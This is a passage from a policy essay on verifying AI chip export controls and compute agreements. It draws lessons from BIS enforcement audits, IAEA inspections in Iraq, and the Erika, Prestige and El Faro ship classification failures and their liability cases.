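Abroad, an operator may even prefer a private firm. The university in Saudi Arabia that runs Shaheen III already works with a private American consultant. A government, by contrast, might see regular visits by another country's officials as an affront to its sovereignty. Officials also can't always complete their checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks that BIS made in fiscal 2022 and 2023 because of concerns about Russia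 and Belarus. BIS rated 94 of them, about one in seven, "unverified", which means that an officer couldn't complete the check, for instance because the company wouldn't cooperate or nobody could find it.

How much secrecy matters also depends on the task. An inspector who only counts chips needs to see the hardware and its serial numbers but doesn't need to log in to anything, so an operator could keep the visit fairly narrow. White-box testing of a model requires broader access, which is a good reason to reserve it for officials or government-appointed experts with security clearance.

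### Verification between rival states

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training runs, and a neutral firm reports that China is complying. The American government would have to trust that nobody in China had bribed or hacked the firm, or threatened its other business there. China would have the same worries about a report on American data centres, so each government would probably want to send its own inspectors.

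Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors kept a permanent watch outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same outside a plant in Utah. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses the treaty as an example of how better verification makes new agreements possible.

Sending inspectors makes the secrecy problem worse, because the host is showing its data centres to a rival government. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Missile inspectors could learn a lot by measuring what left the factory, but nobody can tell what a chip is computing by looking at the building, or even at the chip.

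The study proposes that trusted equipment do most of the inspection. This would require special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can run computations without revealing the secrets in them. In outline, hardware in a Chinese data centre would supply evidence about what the chips there had done, the shared site would check this evidence against the agreed rules, and the Americans would learn the result without seeing the model. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to re-run some of a data centre's declared jobs needs the same kind of trusted site.

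The United States and China would both have to be able to examine the equipment. If American engineers built it alone, China would suspect that it leaked secrets, and if Chinese engineers built it alone, the United States would suspect that it always reported compliance. A private company could still manufacture and maintain it, but neither government would accept the company's word that it worked.

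Harack and colleagues think countries could verify rules about computation in data centres after a few years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers can train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. But they say countries can't verify such rules today. Until the necessary equipment exists, rivals would have to rely on counting chips and on their own intelligence gathering.

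### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspection offers a compromise between a private firm and a rival's officials, because the inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which answers to its member states collectively. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much fresh material within a month. A chip inspectorate would need similarly clear targets for quantity and time. The nearest equivalents so far are Scher and Thiergart's modest cluster of 5,000 chips and the six months that Aarne and Grunewald allow for detecting diversion.

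In the 1980s the agency's inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of this work was at Tuwaitha, a complex that IAEA inspectors had been visiting throughout. The agency's inspectors did not depend on Iraq for fees, but they missed the programme because they checked only what Iraq had declared.

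In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives it more information and wider access and lets inspectors take environmental samples. Swabs can pick up traces of uranium enrichment, whereas chips leave nothing comparable. A large data centre does use a lot of electricity and is visible to satellites, but this evidence becomes less useful if developers can train across many small sites.

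The best way to detect an undeclared data centre is probably to combine sales records, satellite images and reports from informants. Governments have satellites and intelligence agencies, which private auditors lack. This seems a stronger argument for public involvement than any comparison of how well public and private inspectors count servers.

Host governments can also bar international inspectors or have reason to distrust them. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's experienced inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. China would surely remember this if someone proposed international inspections of its data centres.

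### What BIS can manage now

The usual objection to public inspectors is that there are too few of them. BIS opened or carried out 2,988 end-use checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year. The annual number rose to 1,840 in fiscal 2025, across 73 countries and every kind of controlled product.

The Singapore office of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers six Southeast Asian countries plus Australia and New Zealand, according to the bureau's *ECO* page for Singapore. Aarne and Grunewald count one export control officer for the region. Their count may be out of date, because BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas by July 2026, up from 11 officers and an analyst in 2022 and 2023. Even two or three people would struggle to cover an area that includes Malaysia, Singapore and Australia.

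BIS has also had trouble following up the checks it orders. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) examined all 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. BIS had left 99 open for months or years. Nobody had carried out 23 of these, and BIS managers didn't know until the auditors told them. Among the other 76, staff hadn't put Chinese parties on a watch list after 13 checks with unsatisfactory results. The case-management system can't send reminders, so supervisors have to look through the files one by one.

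These findings are embarrassing, but some of the numbers sound worse than they are. The 642 checks covered about one in 14,600 exports, but BIS points out that it has no authority over most American exports and that many, such as farm products, don't need a security check. The goods in the 23 missed checks were worth a total of $1.75 million, the price of about 35 advanced chips at $50,000 each. It is more worrying that managers didn't know the checks were missing, because they could have overlooked a much larger shipment in the same way.

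In an earlier audit, on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department's inspector general also criticised how BIS chooses what to check. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and one looked back twelve months while another looked back five years. The inspector general asked BIS to estimate how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused because it thought a numerical target would encourage officers to rush. That worry is reasonable, but without an estimate Congress can't tell how many inspectors to pay for.

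BIS's leaders agree that it is too small. Peters, who runs its enforcement unit, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that the misuse of American technology was outpacing the bureau's resources. The unit's budget was $87 million in fiscal 2025 and $122 million in fiscal 2026. In July 2026 Kessler, the head of BIS, asked Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) to raise it to $301 million for fiscal 2027, which would increase the unit's positions from 299 to 669 and its officials overseas from 25 to 65.

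The budget request for the whole bureau is $450 million, up from $235 million (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would provide all of it, while the Senate committee's figure is $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). BIS doesn't have the money yet because a stopgap law holds agencies at their 2026 levels until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

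Export control officers made roughly 1,600 checks in fiscal 2025. If 25 officials can do that many in a year, the 65 that BIS would have with the money could do about 4,200. The earlier example with 519 sites and a million chips needs about 3,100 inspections a year. The enlarged BIS could do these, but would have only about 1,100 checks left for aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else.

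This is a stronger argument against relying on BIS as it stands than against public inspection in general. At $30,000 each, ten times Aarne and Grunewald's apparent figure, 3,100 inspections would cost $93 million a year. Congress could charge chip owners for this, and Stein and colleagues suggest funding public bodies partly through industry fees. Recruiting and training the inspectors before the chips were gone would be harder.

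### Dividing the work

As a compromise, accredited private firms could do most of the inspections, while BIS reinspects a random sample of the sites they pass and investigates suspected smuggling. American regulation of radio devices already works somewhat like this. Stein and colleagues estimate that fewer than 30 officials work on the radio audits, compared with about 1,800 in aviation.

This saves so much labour because the number of re-inspections depends on the number of auditors and hardly at all on the number of sites. Suppose an auditor wrongly passes a share $p$ of its sites, and officials revisit $n$ of them at random and always notice the mistake. The chance that they catch at least one is

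$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an auditor gets one site in twenty wrong, BIS has a 95 per cent chance of catching it with 59 visits, whether the auditor inspects 1,000 sites or 10,000. BIS could therefore test ten auditors with 590 visits a year, which even its present staff might manage if they cut back on other work. To have the same chance of catching an auditor that gets only one site in a hundred wrong, BIS would need 299 visits.

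Officials would have to arrive soon after the auditor and without warning, since otherwise they couldn't tell whether the chips had been missing when the auditor came. They would also have to act on what they found, and BIS's record with its Chinese watch list is not encouraging, though it agreed to the inspector general's recommendations.

Sampling tests whether the auditor is competent and honest. It is a poor way to find a particular smuggler, because a sample of 59 will usually miss a single bad site among thousands. A sample drawn from declared sites also can't include undeclared ones, so BIS would still need intelligence and sales records.

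### Can a weak government police strong verifiers?

Weil objects that officials may lack the expertise to judge IVOs, and this objection applies to some extent to any accredited inspector. If officials did have the expertise, they could perhaps do the verification themselves, so asking governments to supervise private verifiers looks circular.

BIS has too few people to visit every data centre, but a trained officer can compare serial numbers with a list as well as an auditor can. The objection confuses this shortage of inspectors with a shortage of knowledge. For counting chips, a few competent officials can supervise many private inspectors, which mostly removes the circularity.

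Shipping shows that governments can check private inspectors without matching their expertise. Many flag states delegate inspection to classification societies because they lack surveyors, and some of these states probably can't judge the societies they use. But port officers inspect a sample of the ships that the societies have passed. They don't need to know how to design a hull to find defects such as a fire door that won't close. Governments then publish the results for each society.

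The answer from shipping has two limits. First, port states do much of the supervising, so a flag state that can't afford surveyors doesn't have to solve the problem alone. BIS, by contrast, would have to negotiate access to data centres abroad or make access a condition of the export licence. Second, port officers carry out thousands of inspections a year and mostly look for faults that a competent person can recognise, such as a broken fire door. An official who reviews an IVO's verdict on whether a model might deceive its developer has no such easily recognised fault to look for, and only a few verdicts to compare.

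A supervisor can sometimes get by with less knowledge than the people it supervises. A judge can weigh the evidence of two engineers without being one, and an official could question two IVOs whose separate assessments of a developer disagreed. Questioning them wouldn't help if both had missed the same danger. Officials would also find it hard to ask good questions if they had never tested a model themselves, which is presumably one reason Stein and colleagues advise public AI safety institutes to build expertise by doing audits.

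The circularity objection is therefore strong for frontier models. Because there are so few developers, the number of inspections isn't the main difficulty, whereas it is for chips. A government that had hired enough experts to check the IVOs' most important judgements would need few more to make those judgements itself.

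## Certified ships that were lost, and who answered for it

Port officers can find a fire door that won't close, but they rarely inspect the inside of a ship's tanks. A corroded tank sank the oil tanker Erika in December 1999, sixteen months after a classification society had given the ship its highest class. The Prestige and the El Faro were also certified by classification societies when they sank in 2002 and 2015. The classification society's share of the blame is fairly clear for the Erika, doubtful for the Prestige, and hard to separate from the US Coast Guard's for the El Faro.

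### The Erika

On 8 December 1999 the Erika, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker, left Dunkirk for Italy with about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Three days later it began to list in a storm in the Bay of Biscay, and the next morning it broke in two. Helicopters rescued all 26 crew, but between 19,000 and 20,000 tonnes of oil escaped, according to Cedre, a French centre that studies water pollution.

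The owner had moved the ship to the Italian society RINA the year before. The *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, by CPEM, the French commission that investigates accidents at sea, describes a two-day survey by RINA in Turkey in February 1998. The surveyor found deck plating that had lost between 18 and 68 per cent of its thickness. The No. 2 ballast tanks, which held seawater when the ship sailed without cargo, had cracked frames and heavy corrosion. The surveyor considered the ship unacceptable unless the owner made major repairs.

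The ship went to a yard in Montenegro that summer. A contractor measured the steel at about 7,000 points and found that many beams across the top of the No. 2 ballast tanks had lost about a quarter of their thickness. The yard replaced part of the structure, and in August RINA gave the ship its highest class. CPEM later thought that 7,000 measurements were too few for a ship of this size. It also noted that RINA's surveyor had not been present throughout the repairs, and that the yard had replaced some of the 16 mm deck plating with 12 mm plating. Marine Link's *Sunken Tanker in State of Corrosion* (2000) reported that French investigators compared the result to a "patchwork of metal sheets".

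In November 1999 a RINA surveyor examined the Erika's ballast tanks again in Sicily. The survey ended on the 24th, though CPEM gives dates that end nine days earlier. The surveyor saw that some of the beams under the deck had thinned but did not measure them. RINA told the owner to have them measured by the end of January 2000 and kept the certificates valid until then. A contractor apparently came aboard at the next port, Cartagena, but lacked some equipment and postponed the job. Nobody came to do it at Corunna or Dunkirk. The ship broke up eighteen days after the survey ended.

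Giving an owner time for repairs is reasonable if the surveyor knows the defect can wait, but this surveyor postponed the measurement that would have shown whether it could.

Oil companies also sent inspectors to the ship seven times in its last year or so, and port officers boarded it twice in 1999. None of them examined the structure of the ballast tanks, partly because tanks are difficult to enter while a ship is handling cargo. BP's inspector did learn from the 1998 measurements that steel in the No. 2 tanks had thinned by up to 26 per cent, and BP withheld approval because of this and other problems. The master knew that these tanks were heavily corroded and that RINA had just surveyed the ship, but couldn't tell how the corrosion affected its strength. In practice, everyone relied on RINA to assess the condition of the tanks.

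RINA did act firmly over Panship, the company that managed the Erika. In August 1999 its auditors found serious failings there, and RINA advised Malta to suspend the company's safety certificate, but Malta did nothing. CPEM thought a suspension might have forced Panship to rethink its procedures and so changed what happened next.

According to Marine Link's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*, RINA's internal investigators thought that a crack low in the Erika's hull had started the break-up, and that people misjudged and mishandled it for 18 hours. CPEM also believed that the failure started at one point and spread, and it criticised the master and Panship for not following their emergency plan. But CPEM considered corrosion and poor maintenance decisive, and thought that nothing could have saved the ship in its last hours. Marine Link reported that RINA said it had acted correctly,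 though it had not gathered information about the Erika's sister ships, all of which had suffered structural problems.

In January 2008 a Paris criminal court convicted RINA along with the ship's owner, its manager and Total, the oil company that had chartered it. The court ordered them to pay a combined €192 million in damages. The experts who advised the French courts had concluded that RINA should have been able to detect the corrosion in 1999, according to ITIC's *Erika* (2024), a case summary from an insurer of maritime businesses.

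RINA claimed immunity because it had certified the ship on behalf of Malta, a sovereign state. In September 2012 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, upheld the ruling that RINA had given up any immunity by taking part in the proceedings. An international convention on oil pollution directs most claims to the shipowner and protects others who provide services to the ship. The court held that this protection didn't cover recklessness, and that RINA had been reckless. ITIC puts the total damage from the spill at about €500 million, of which RINA paid €35.8 million, or 7 per cent.

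### The EU's Erika laws

The European Union responded with three sets of laws. In 2001 and 2002 it tightened the rules for societies that work for EU governments, required more port inspections of risky ships, and brought forward the retirement of single-hull tankers, which have only one layer of steel between the oil and the sea. Later in 2002 it set up the European Maritime Safety Agency, whose staff now check the societies' work by inspecting their offices and visiting ships. The EU also required governments to prepare plans for sheltering damaged ships.

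The 2009 laws deal most directly with inspectors. Under them, the European Commission can fine a recognised organisation up to 5 per cent of its turnover or withdraw its recognition. When a ship changes society, the old society must give the new one the ship's complete history, as CPEM had recommended. The societies also had to set up an independent body to assess their quality systems. IACS helped turn that body into a legal entity in 2024.

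The power to impose fines matters because withdrawing recognition from a large society would disrupt thousands of ships whose owners had done nothing wrong. If a government could punish a large chip auditor only by revoking its licence, it would have the same difficulty, and the auditor would know that the threat was hard to carry out.

### The Prestige

On 13 November 2002, the Prestige, a 26-year-old Bahamian-flagged tanker, was carrying 76,972 tonnes of heavy fuel oil off north-west Spain when a large wave struck it. The crew heard a loud bang, and within ten minutes the ship was leaning about 20 degrees to starboard. Seawater had burst into the empty No. 3 starboard wing tank and then into the empty tank in front of it. Six days later the ship broke in two and sank about 130 miles offshore. It released an estimated 63,000 tonnes of oil, according to Marine Link.

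The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had surveyed that tank closely at a shipyard in Guangzhou in the spring of 2001. According to the Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Report of the investigation into the loss of the Bahamian registered tanker* (2004), the yard replaced a lot of corroded steel, and measurements showed the rest was within limits. But many of the parts it replaced had been new in 1996. As was normal, ABS kept no record of how thin the discarded steel had become, so investigators couldn't work out how fast the tank had been corroding.

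ABS did not have to look inside No. 3 wing tank at the next annual survey because it counted as a cargo tank. It counted as one because a loading manual approved in March 2001 allowed the ship to carry oil there, though the ship carried cargo in it only once. If it had counted as a ballast tank, the rules would have required a look inside every year, because it had no protective coating.

At the annual survey in Dubai in May 2002, the rules required the ABS surveyor to enter any ballast tank next to a heated cargo tank. The surveyor asked the master whether the ship could heat its cargo, apparently misunderstood the answer, and recorded that it could not, so nobody inspected the No. 2 ballast tanks. The surveyor also didn't consult the file of earlier survey reports on board. The Bahamas investigators concluded that these mistakes had no significant link to the sinking, because the hull had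 probably failed first in No. 3.

Investigators established fairly well where the Prestige's hull failed, but not why. They could not rule out damage from other vessels coming alongside in St Petersburg, metal fatigue, the failure of an internal bulkhead, stresses where new steel joined old, or corrosion. They thought a combination of these was most likely. ABS's analysts favoured damage from vessels alongside. They had no evidence that this had happened to the Prestige, but a sister ship had suffered similar damage in 1989, according to Marine Link.

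Both accounts come from interested parties. Damage from another vessel would be the most convenient explanation for ABS, and ABS had certified the ship on behalf of the Bahamas. IACS, to which ABS belongs, audited the surveys and found them thorough, with some reservations. Observers from the European Commission and the International Maritime Organization watched the audit and did not dissent.

The damaged ship's sinking is easier to explain. The crew flooded tanks on the port side to level the ship, which raised the bending load on the hull to 21 per cent above the normal limit. The master and the salvage company both asked for a place of refuge, but the Spanish authorities ordered the ship out to sea. They would not fly the salvage team to the ship until the team's leader signed an undertaking to take the ship 120 miles offshore. The Bahamas investigators blame the authorities for delaying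 the team by more than eight hours, and criticise them for not assessing the hull although a Spanish surveyor was on board to get the engine started. Portugal later kept the ship out of its waters too.

Spain refused the Prestige shelter because an expert had advised that nobody could transfer the oil to another ship where the Prestige lay, and because the authorities believed that the oil would solidify at 3°C and mostly stay in the wreck if it sank in deep water. The oil's actual solidifying point was nearer −3°C. The investigators accept that a large spill in a sheltered inlet would have been severe, but it would have stayed in one place. Instead, the ship leaked along its whole route and polluted a long stretch of coast. ABS, too, calculated that the damaged hull was at first strong enough to stay afloat.

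The refusal of refuge therefore probably turned a badly damaged ship into a wreck, but it doesn't explain why the side of a ship in class gave way. The investigators called the weather rough but not exceptional, apart from the odd very steep wave.

Spain sued ABS in New York for about $1 billion. In August 2012 a federal appeals court upheld judgment for ABS because Spain had not produced enough evidence that the society had been reckless. The court did not decide whether the surveys were good or whether a classification society owes a coastal state any duty, so gCaptain's report that ABS was "cleared" is right about the lawsuit but not about the surveys. In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court convicted the master and held the ship's P&I club liable for up to $1 billion. The club then fought that liability for years in the English courts.

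### The El Faro

The El Faro left Florida for Puerto Rico on 29 September 2015 with vehicles, containers and a crew of 33, as NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro* records. The 40-year-old ship sank two days later in Hurricane Joaquin, and nobody survived. ABS classed the ship and did much of the government's inspection work on it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, mainly blamed the captain for not avoiding the hurricane, but it criticised the operator, TOTE Services, too. Water entered through an open hatch and probably through a broken seawater pipe to the emergency fire pump. The ventilation openings to the cargo holds most likely stayed open throughout, according to Professional Mariner's *El Faro*. The crew had no plan for controlling the flooding, because the rules required one only on newer ships. A better survey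 might not have saved the ship.

The investigation still found serious problems with the inspections. In the mid-1990s, owners complained that the Coast Guard and the classification societies were inspecting the same things and delaying their ships. The Coast Guard responded with the Alternate Compliance Program, under which a society does specified inspections on its behalf. Marine Link reports that the Coast Guard signed an agreement with ABS in January 1995. By 2017, six societies had this authority.

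After the El Faro sank, inspectors found badly corroded ventilation trunks on its sister ship, the El Yunque. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro* reports that investigators had similar concerns about several other ships in the programme, so they extended their inquiry to all of it. They found a pattern of deficiencies on some of the ships and called for "seminal change", according to The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*.

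In a memo quoted by PenBay Pilot, the Coast Guard listed three contributing factors: TOTE's ineffective safety management, ABS's failure to uncover or resolve longstanding deficiencies, and its own failure to oversee ABS. It admitted that in general it "has not sustained the proficiency and policy framework" to do so. The Coast Guard once had the expertise to judge ABS's work but lost some of it by delegating inspections, which is the danger of asking officials to supervise work they no longer do themselves.

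In 1983 the coal ship Marine Electric sank off Virginia, killing 31 people, after inspectors had passed it with holes in its hatch covers. Despite that warning, the NTSB found similar problems when it investigated the El Faro, which sank 32 years later, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases its Final Report on the El Faro Tragedy*.

TOTE settled with the families, and the Coast Guard sought civil, not criminal, penalties against the company (Claims Journal, 2017). ABS kept its authority to inspect. The NTSB made 29 recommendations to the Coast Guard, ten to TOTE, nine to IACS and one to ABS, according to gCaptain's *NTSB Determines Probable Cause of El Faro Sinking*. In 2018 Congress required the Coast Guard to supervise the societies more closely.

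### Why societies seldom pay

RINA's payment was unusual because English and American courts rarely make a classification society compensate people who lose money when a ship it passed sinks. The leading English case concerns the Nicholas H, a bulk carrier that developed cracks in its hull in 1986. A surveyor from the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai recommended permanent repairs in dry dock but accepted temporary welding after the owner objected. The welding soon failed, and the ship sank with cargo worth about $6.2 million. The shipowner could legally limit its liability and paid about $500,000, so the cargo's owners sued the society for the rest.

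In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the cargo owners by four votes to one, even though it assumed that the surveyor had been careless. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who both insured against it. The majority reasoned that if cargo owners could also sue the society, it would need insurance too, and shipowners would end up paying for it. The majority also noted that the cargo owners had had no dealings with the society, and feared that societies would become defensive and refuse urgent inspections of damaged ships. Lord Lloyd dissented because the ship could not have continued its voyage without the surveyor's approval, and he saw no reason to exempt the society from the ordinary law of negligence.

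The majority's reasoning is fairly persuasive for insured cargo. It is much weaker for a fisherman whose coast is covered in oil, or for a sailor's family, since neither has agreed to divide the risk with the shipowner.

The American case of *Sundance Cruises* shows why courts hesitate to hold a classification society liable even when its own client sues. In 1984 a cruise ship struck a rock off Canada and sank, shortly after the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had certified it. The owner sued ABS for $264 million, saying it had missed defects that let the flooding spread. In 1993 a federal appeals court said the claim was so much larger than ABS's $85,000 fee that the parties couldn't have meant ABS to take on this risk. It also held that an owner, who is responsible for the ship's condition, can't treat the certificate as a guarantee.

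The claim against ABS was about 3,100 times its fee. If one inspection in a thousand led to a claim of this size, ABS would have to set aside $264,000 per inspection, about three times what it charged. American courts do allow some claims for misleading certificates. In 2003 an appeals court upheld a ship buyer's award of about $330,000 against Nippon Kaiji Kyokai, because the society had known that the buyer would rely on its certificate.

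Societies also limit their liability by contract, often to a multiple of their fee. A limit of ten times the fee would have reduced the Sundance claim to $850,000, or 0.3 per cent of the loss. These clauses bind the client, but they generally can't stop a claim by a third party, who has to rely on the general law.

Under EU law, if a court holds a government liable for an accident and finds that a recognised organisation's negligence caused it, the government can recover money from the organisation. The agreement between them may cap this amount, but at no less than €4 million for death or injury and €2 million for damage to property. There can be no cap for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. These minimums are small compared with the €500 million of damage from the Erika, and they protect the government, so victims still need another legal basis for suing the organisation directly.

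A society that inspects for a government may also claim that government's immunity from lawsuits. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a claim in *LG v Rina* (2020). A Panamanian ferry that RINA had certified sank in the Red Sea in 2006, and more than 1,000 people died. Survivors and relatives sued in Genoa, where RINA is based, and RINA argued that it was immune because it had acted for Panama. The court held that checking a ship against set requirements for a fee is not normally an exercise of public power, even when a government delegates the work. An Italian court could therefore hear the case if it found that RINA had not used such powers. The ruling makes it easier to sue a society in Europe, but claimants still have to prove that the society was at fault.

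### Would liability make certificates more accurate?

Liability could make surveyors more careful. De Bruyne, in *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies*, argues that a society that may have to pay for a bad certificate will take this into account when it decides how thoroughly to inspect. In the standard economic theory, a company takes a precaution if it costs less than the damages it can expect to avoid. If the precaution costs $B$ and reduces the probability of a loss $L$ by $\Delta p$, and liability has a cap $C$, the society will pay for it when

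$$B < \Delta p \cdot \min(L, C)$$

Suppose an extra day of measuring steel costs €20,000 and reduces the chance of a €500 million spill by 1 in 10,000. The public gains €50,000 on average, so the society should do it. But if the society's liability is capped at €2 million, it saves only €200 on average. Even if it expected to pay what RINA paid, it would save only about €3,600. The cap would have to be above €200 million for avoided damages alone to justify the extra day.

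De Bruyne acknowledges that some studies find liability changes people's behaviour less than economists expect. Drivers, for instance, already have a strong reason to avoid accidents, because they could be hurt. But De Bruyne expects liability to affect a classification society more, because it is a professional organisation that can weigh costs and risks. The best evidence De Bruyne cites comes from American hospitals, where preventable harm to patients increased after states capped malpractice damages. This makes the argument plausible, but a hospital faces many more claims than a society does, so it is reminded to be careful much more often. De Bruyne also warns that a society's public role can weaken the deterrent, for instance if it shares a government's immunity.

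The usual reply is that nobody would certify ships if liability were unlimited. Suppose a society classes 10,000 ships and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a €500 million judgment against it. The expected cost is €500 million a year, or €50,000 a ship. The owner of a large tanker could perhaps afford that on top of the fee, but the owner of a small coaster might not. The irregular timing of claims would be a bigger problem. Two in one year would cost €1 billion, which few societies could survive without insurance, and insurers might refuse to sell it.

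This is a good argument against unlimited liability, but a weak one for a cap of a few million euros, because a society could insure against a much higher limit and stay in business after a disaster. The FRONTIER Act protects the inspector more than most shipping law does, since victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct. On the evidence CPEM collected, RINA's surveyor in Sicily was careless at worst, so under such a rule the Erika's victims would probably have recovered nothing from RINA.

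### How often ships are lost

Investigators wrote about these three ships because they sank, so their reports can't be used to estimate how often certificates are wrong. The insurer Allianz recorded 27 losses of ships over 100 gross tons in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the 1990s. Tanker spills of more than 700 tonnes also fell, from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about eight a year in the 1990s and fewer than two a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, which advises on spills from ships.

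Better classification probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. Over the same period, tankers got double hulls, ships got satellite navigation and better weather forecasts, and governments introduced port state control and rules on safety management. Nearly all large trading ships are in class, so there is no good comparison group. Ships outside the main societies tend to be smaller, and might sink more often for that reason alone.

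Few classed ships are lost. Even if all 27 ships lost in 2024 had been among the roughly 57,000 that IACS members class, the loss rate would have been one in 2,100, and some of the 27 were fishing vessels, which often aren't in class. But the loss rate understates how often surveyors make mistakes, because most ships with an undetected defect don't sink that year. Port inspections provide a better measure. In the Paris MoU's figures for 2025, at most about one inspection in 160 led to a detention for which a recognised organisation was responsible, and the inspected ships were chosen partly for their risk. There are no comparable figures yet for AI chips, and a low number of reported diversions could mean only that nobody is finding them.

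### The same failures in a data centre

An auditor could repeat the mistake made on the Erika by giving an operator time to explain missing chips. Suppose 400 servers don't respond to attestation requests, and the operator says they are waiting for spare parts. The auditor gives the operator until the end of January to produce a full count and leaves the certificate valid. By then the servers could be in another country. A sensible rule would let auditors postpone repairs but not the count. Checking immediately is easier with servers than with ships, because an auditor can read serial numbers without waiting for special equipment.

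Whether anyone had to look inside a tank on the Prestige depended on how the ship's papers described it. A data centre operator could similarly keep a hall out of the inspection by describing it as storage for spares or as still under construction. An auditor who just writes down a manager's answer about whether the hall contains working chips is relying on the client, as the surveyor in Dubai did. The auditor should open the door and check how much electricity the hall uses, whatever the operator calls it.

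A failure like the El Faro's would take longer to develop. BIS might accept an auditor's certificates for ten years, while insurers and lenders accepted them because BIS did. By then, BIS might have nobody left who had ever counted chips in a data centre, so its officials couldn't tell a careful audit from a careless one. If BIS's own staff made the 59 random visits a year that would test an auditor's work, those visits would also help prevent this.

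## Does payment by the inspected company weaken inspection?

Random visits by BIS would matter even more because the operator of a data centre would choose and pay its own auditor. De Bruyne notes that shipowners pay classification societies in the same way. A society wants the owner's next fee, so the National Academies' claim that the societies have no conflict of interest is true at most in the narrow sense that a society doesn't own the ship or trade in its cargo.

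### How the conflict arises

Payment by the inspected company does little harm if the fee is fixed and due whatever the survey finds. It becomes a problem when the company can also choose the surveyor and switch to another after an unwelcome result.

Suppose an owner has 40 ships and pays a classification society $50,000 a year for each, or $2 million in all. The society's surveyor finds corroded frames in one ship, and the repair would cost $400,000. The owner says another society would probably let the repair wait. If there is a one in four chance that the owner will move the whole fleet, insisting on the repair costs the society $500,000 a year in expected fees. Giving way costs it nothing unless the frames fail or someone else finds the corrosion.

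Several large societies have sister companies, such as ABS Consulting, that sell engineering advice, so the owner may also buy advice from the same group. The owner's business is then worth more to the group than the survey fees alone, and a surveyor may have to judge work that a colleague recommended.

The flag state ought to act as a check on the classification society, which does much of its work on the state's behalf. But many registries earn fees from foreign owners, who can change flags as easily as they can change societies. If a society is strict, it could therefore lose a client and the state could lose a ship. Crews and people living on the coast have no say in the choice of flag or society.

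The main incentive for strict inspection is reputation. An owner with good ships wants a certificate that insurers and port officers trust, so a society can win business by being strict. Competition for these owners improves inspections, but societies also compete for owners who just want a certificate, which makes inspections worse.

### Owners who change society

People in shipping call it "class hopping" when an owner switches classification societies in the hope of more lenient treatment. The shipping newspaper TradeWinds gave the Transatlantic, a small ship built in 1997, as an example of how this may happen.

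Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, looked for a general pattern in six years of port inspections of 7,500 ships. Port authorities consider a ship's flag and classification society when deciding which ships to inspect, so an owner might change either one to make inspection less likely. Cariou and Wolff used bivariate probit models, which estimate the chances of two yes-or-no events together. These models are useful here because a hidden cause, such as the sale of the ship, may lead to a change of both flag and society.

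They found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and society, and that ships which had changed before were more likely to do so again. We would expect this if some owners shop around, but there are more innocent explanations. The old society may have driven a bad ship out, which would be to its credit. Bad ships may also be sold more often, and a new owner may prefer a different society.

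The result also shows only which ships move, not how the new society treats them. Studying that would require comparing the faults that port officers found on ships before and after they moved with those found on similar ships that stayed. Even this comparison would miss cases where an owner threatened to leave and the surveyor gave way, because those ships never moved. The threat of class hopping could therefore do a lot of damage even if class hopping itself is rare.

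### The best and worst societies

Port inspections measure the results more directly. In 2012 the Paris MoU began publishing a list that focused on the role of classification societies. *Flag and Class* (Laursen, 2012) described the list as an effort to "name and shame" poor performers. The table gives some of the latest three-year results, from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It counts only detentions for which port officers held the society responsible.

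| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% |
| Lloyd's Register | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% |
| Bureau Veritas | 12,261 | 31 | 0.25% |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.6% |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% |

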